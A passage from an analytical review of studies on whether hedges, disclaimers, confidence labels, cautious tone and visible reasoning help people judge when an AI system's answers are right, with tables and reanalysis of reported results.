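| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 0.128 / 0.132 | 0.509 / 0.711 / 0.510 | 66.0 / 65.4 / 24.5 |

Banning the phrases lowered ECE in seven of the nine models. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence and that a simple prompt can correct it without hurting performance. But their table shows that R1 Llama, the model whose ECE improved most, fell in accuracy from 62.0% to 25.1%, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Its calibration improved because it gave low confidence to answers that were now mostly wrong.

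The evidence that these phrases cause overconfidence is also weaker than it looks. If they did, encouraging them should have raised ECE, but it lowered ECE in five models. In five of the nine models, banning and encouraging the phrases gave ECEs within 0.006 of each other. Leaving out R1 Llama, average ECE fell by 0.049 when the phrases were banned and by 0.032 when they were encouraged. About two thirds of the improvement from banning them might therefore come from having the model reason again under any extra instruction. Banning the phrases did raise average AUROC from 0.582 to 0.618, while encouraging them left it at 0.579, so the choice of phrases may have had some effect on discrimination. The effect of banning them on AUROC also varied widely, from a gain of 0.20 in Phi-4 mini to a loss of 0.16 in R1 Llama.

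The interventions in these experiments are hard to classify as stylistic or structural. Adding "perhaps" to a finished answer can't affect the model's rating of that answer, but adding it to the reasoning can, because the rating comes later. Models also often check a result after writing "wait", so banning the word could remove the check too. Ozaki and colleagues didn't measure whether the models checked their work less often. A better test would reword the phrases and keep the steps that follow them, as Yoon and colleagues tried to do with hedges.

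## Whether hedges and disclaimers help readers

The best argument for output wrappers is that a warning may stop a reader from acting on a wrong answer, even if it changes neither the answer nor the model's confidence in it.

A fair test of this defence also has to count the right answers that a warning leads people to reject. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Let *r* be the share of right answers that readers accept and *w* the share of wrong answers that they accept. The gap between the two measures how well readers tell them apart. If accepting counts as high confidence and rejecting as low,

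$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + (r - w)}{2}$$

so a gap of zero is chance. Some studies use the ratio *r*/*w* instead, which can make blanket caution look helpful. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance from 90% to 50% for right answers and from 80% to 40% for wrong ones. The ratio rises from 1.13 to 1.25, but the gap is still 10 points.

### How readers take a plain answer

The case for hedges begins with the fact that people treat an answer without one as confident. The clearest evidence dates from the chatbots of 2023. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and about as often when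 it began plainly, with words such as "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

A hedge can therefore have a very large effect on readers. But participants never saw the answers and were unlikely to know the capitals, so they could rely only on the wording. People who can judge an answer's content would probably depend less on its wording.

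### A disclaimer on every answer

In a preregistered experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Two questions were hard logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Two others asked how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in a photographed jar. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the advice, so that half of the advice on the logic problems was wrong.

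One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer after it, which began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the model might not know the user's full context. A third saw the advice with words highlighted if the model had given them a low probability. The last group saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows the results on the logic problems, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The gap is calculated from the published rates.

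| Addition to the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 10 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 | 1.62 |
| Unlikely words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was wrong or right. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions generally reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. With the disclaimer, however, participants followed less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, and the improvement in the ratio was statistically significant (*p* = .04). The 27-point gap between their rates of following right and wrong advice corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, compared with 0.55 without the disclaimer.

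This result is better than the argument about blanket caution predicts. If a disclaimer only lowered readers' confidence in the text, they should have followed less of the right advice as well as less of the wrong advice. The argument leaves out that a fixed sentence can also remind readers to check the advice, and checking can separate right from wrong. A logic problem suits this well because the question contains everything needed to test the advice.

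The results for the jars are consistent with this explanation. Many of the beans were hidden, so participants had little to check the advice against, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. Bo and colleagues counted a guess as reliance if it moved far enough towards the advice, and they used three thresholds for how far was enough. The disclaimer widened the gap by 7, 2 or 3 points, depending on the threshold. At the strictest threshold, the ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.91 although the gap grew only from 15 to 18 points, much as in the constructed example.

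However, participants spent about as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, whether or not they saw the disclaimer, so any more careful checking took little extra time.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Each group made only about 170 relevant decisions on the logic problems. The researchers tested three interventions on several measures without correcting for the number of tests. Correcting for the three interventions alone would lower the significance threshold from .05 to about .017. Their tests also appear to be one-sided, because they report a *p*-value of .5 for two groups with identical rates, and a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test of the disclaimer's effect would give a *p*-value of roughly .08.

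Better reliance did not measurably improve participants' answers either. Accuracy on the logic problems rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, with no significant difference between the groups. If every participant had chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, accuracy would have been 62.1%.

Across all groups on these problems, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after a correct decision. The disclaimer had a further benefit here, because among people who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group's confidence rose significantly less when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

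### Hedges that follow the errors

A hedge can help readers more than a fixed disclaimer if it appears mainly on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much this matters in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle task. In the task, a person who can see the target pattern describes pieces to an AI system, which picks them from a set of 24 and places them. The person usually can't see the result. After an instruction such as "the pink spiral piece", the system may place the wrong pink spiral and report that it has followed the instruction.

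The researchers showed such exchanges to 210 people and asked what they would do next, for example accept the move or undo it. Each participant saw one of five versions, all based on the same placements by GPT-4.1. One version had the system's original messages, and another added a view of the board. The other three added a precise description of the chosen piece, one without hedges and two with hedges on some moves. In one hedged version, the researchers used the correct solutions to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went.

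| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| With description, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| With description, hedges from the system's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description alone helped a great deal, even though it did not express doubt or make the system sound less confident. It gave people something to compare with the instruction. This fits the disclaimer results, where people also did better when they had a way to check.

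Adding accurate hedges to the description helped further. Acceptance of the wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%, while acceptance of right moves did not change significantly. With the hedges, people judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

The hedges based on the system's own uncertainty had the same wording, and participants rated the system as sounding about equally confident in both versions (57 and 59 on a scale from 0 to 100). Yet the gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves was 27 points smaller with these hedges. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not a significant change, while acceptance of hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues treat the drop for right moves as descriptive, but it suggests that hedging can reduce acceptance of right moves more than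 it reduces acceptance of wrong ones.

To place these hedges, the researchers had asked the model separately for a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that each available piece was the intended one. They then computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

and added a hedge whenever it exceeded 1.34. An even split between four pieces would give 1.39, so the threshold corresponds to slightly less doubt than that.

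This rule was a poor guide to errors. It hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of its hedges were on wrong moves. But about 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. Bayes' rule shows how little such a hedge should change a reader's mind. If *h* stands for the presence of a hedge,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid h)}{P(\text{right} \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid \text{wrong})}{P(h \mid \text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

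The odds that a move was wrong were about 1.8 to 1 before accounting for the hedge and 2.2 to 1 after, an increase by a factor of only about 1.25. Participants cut their acceptance of hedged moves far more than that increase justified. A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't change the odds at all.

The system's uncertainty was a weak signal partly because it barely reflected one common source of error, confusion between similar pieces. When Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the intended one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the entropy hardly changed, because the model often shifted probability to a look-alike instead of dividing it between the candidates. Over the full set of recordings and three models, entropy had an AUROC of 0.55–0.66 for identifying wrong placements.

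A better signal, such as agreement between repeated answers, might give better results, and researchers could test the wrapper that chooses hedges from such agreement on readers in the same way. The puzzle study is also a limited guide to live use because participants judged recorded moves, so their choices had no consequences. Its perfect hedges relied on the correct solutions, which nobody using a real system has. The 34% is therefore closer to a best case than to what a developer should expect.

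### Confidence labels that match or mislead

The same dependence appears when a system uses explicit confidence labels. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's advice, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles.

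In the study, a label counted as calibrated if it matched the advice (high when the advice was right, low when it was wrong) and as miscalibrated if it was reversed. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Eight puzzles had matching labels, seven had reversed labels and five had medium ones. After the advice, accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels. The study's measure of appropriate reliance, which also gives credit for suitable changes in participants' own confidence, was 0.47 for matching labels and 0.25 for reversed ones.

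Reversed labels made people more likely to adopt wrong advice with a high label, and people often ignored right advice with a low one. Among participants whose first answer was wrong, Fregosi and colleagues found that the odds of rejecting right advice rather than accepting it were 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with reversed ones. A value above 1 means that rejection was more common.

The 18-point difference in accuracy gains shows how strongly people follow labels, but not how much improving calibration would help in practice, because labels in real systems fall between always right and always wrong. The comparison also involves different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Participants also had little opportunity to learn how far to trust the labels, since eight of the 15 high and low labels they saw matched the advice,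 which is close to chance.

People's ratings also depended more on how confident a label was than on whether that confidence was accurate. On a four-point scale, they rated advice with a high-confidence label as more useful than advice with a low-confidence one (2.48 and 1.87). Matching labels raised ratings by only 0.12 points over reversed ones. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have little reason to add hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found a similar preference in training data. A publicly available reward model, which learns from human ratings which answers to favour, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

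### Cautious tone in an explanation

The tone of a model's explanation could affect how closely people read it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people each to read one explanation of a model's reasoning about a moral question involving an image, and to report whether it contained an error. Some explanations were sound, while others omitted a needed step, contradicted themselves or contained invented details. The researchers also changed the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" for a hedged version and "definitely" or "without doubt" for a confident one.

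| Tone | Reported an error (95% interval) | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% (44.0–56.8) | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% (40.9–53.2) | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% (34.6–46.7) | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording significantly reduced the share of people who reported an error. Hedged wording raised it by 3.4 points over neutral wording, well within the margin of error. Developers therefore have better evidence for removing "definitely" and "without doubt" from explanations than for adding "perhaps". Neither wording had a clear effect on agreement or trust.

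Park and colleagues describe the percentages for the three tones as rates of error detection, averaged over the three kinds of flawed explanation. People reported an error in 39.4% of explanations with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with invented details. These rates average 58%, but the percentages for the three tones average 46%, which fits only if they also include sound explanations. Since 15.5% of readers reported errors in sound explanations too, a confident tone may have made people less inclined to report any error, whether or not there was one. Park and colleagues found the largest effect of tone on omissions, which suggests that some real errors went unnoticed.

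People who failed to notice a flaw in an explanation agreed with the verdict almost as much (4.08) as people who had read a sound explanation (4.21), while those who noticed the flaw agreed less (3.30). Omissions are hard to find because readers have to notice something that isn't there. The puzzle study and the disclaimer study suggest giving readers something specific to check, which a general tone of caution does not do.

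### What visible reasoning does to self-assessment

Some chatbots show users their reasoning, partly so that users can check it. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge their own performance. In a preregistered experiment, 559 participants each worked on ten LSAT-style problems with a chatbot's help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw its full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer. Participants then estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

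| Format | Actual score (of 10) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Full reasoning | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |
| Summary of reasoning | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |

All three groups overestimated their scores. Neither form of reasoning made the estimates more accurate, although the researchers had predicted that summaries would. People who saw the full reasoning overestimated the most, but only because they scored lower. Their estimates were the same as those of the answer-only group.

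The lower scores in the group shown full reasoning may be due to other differences between the groups. GPT-5 does not show its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but the models' explanations could still have differed in clarity. Participants in that group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The comparison between answers alone and summaries is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. In that comparison, summaries increased trust but did not improve scores or self-assessment.

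Participants also rated their confidence in each solution. These ratings distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC between 0.56 and 0.59 in all three groups. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.289 and 0.342, worse than the 0.25 someone would get by giving 50% confidence every time. Readers who can't tell when their own answers are right will also find it hard to act on advice to rely on their own judgement.

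### Whether repeated warnings lose their effect

A disclaimer may stop working once people have seen it many times. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and expect it to be a problem in long-term use, but their experiment could not test it because each participant saw the disclaimer on only four pieces of advice. They suggest that fixed disclaimers may suit new or occasional users best.

The closest evidence on repetition is about hedges. In a second part of their study, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had people answer 50 trivia questions in a row with an AI system's help. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. After each round, they found out whether they had chosen well. Each version of the test had 25 participants, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless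 ones, which probably raised the scores.

When confident wording always accompanied right answers and hedges always accompanied wrong ones, participants learned that the hedges were accurate. The share of hedged answers they relied on fell from 7% in the early rounds to about 1% after 20 rounds.

The same kind of learning could make a fixed disclaimer less effective. Readers who see it after every answer, and later find that most of those answers were right, learn that it carries no information about any particular answer. It could still remind them to check, but a familiar reminder is easy to skip. Bo and colleagues mention the alternative of adding disclaimers only where errors are likely. This would make them less repetitive, but they would then be selective hedges, which need a reliable signal of error.

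Hedges can also become less useful if a system leaves them off some of its wrong answers. In another version of the trivia test, the system gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds, and its wording was accurate in the remaining 30. Participants made the best choice in only 86% of those later rounds. They also relied on hedged answers more often than people had in the first part of the study (9% compared with 3%), although every hedged answer was wrong. When the early mistakes were unnecessary hedges on right answers instead, participants recovered fully and made the best choice in 98% of the later rounds.
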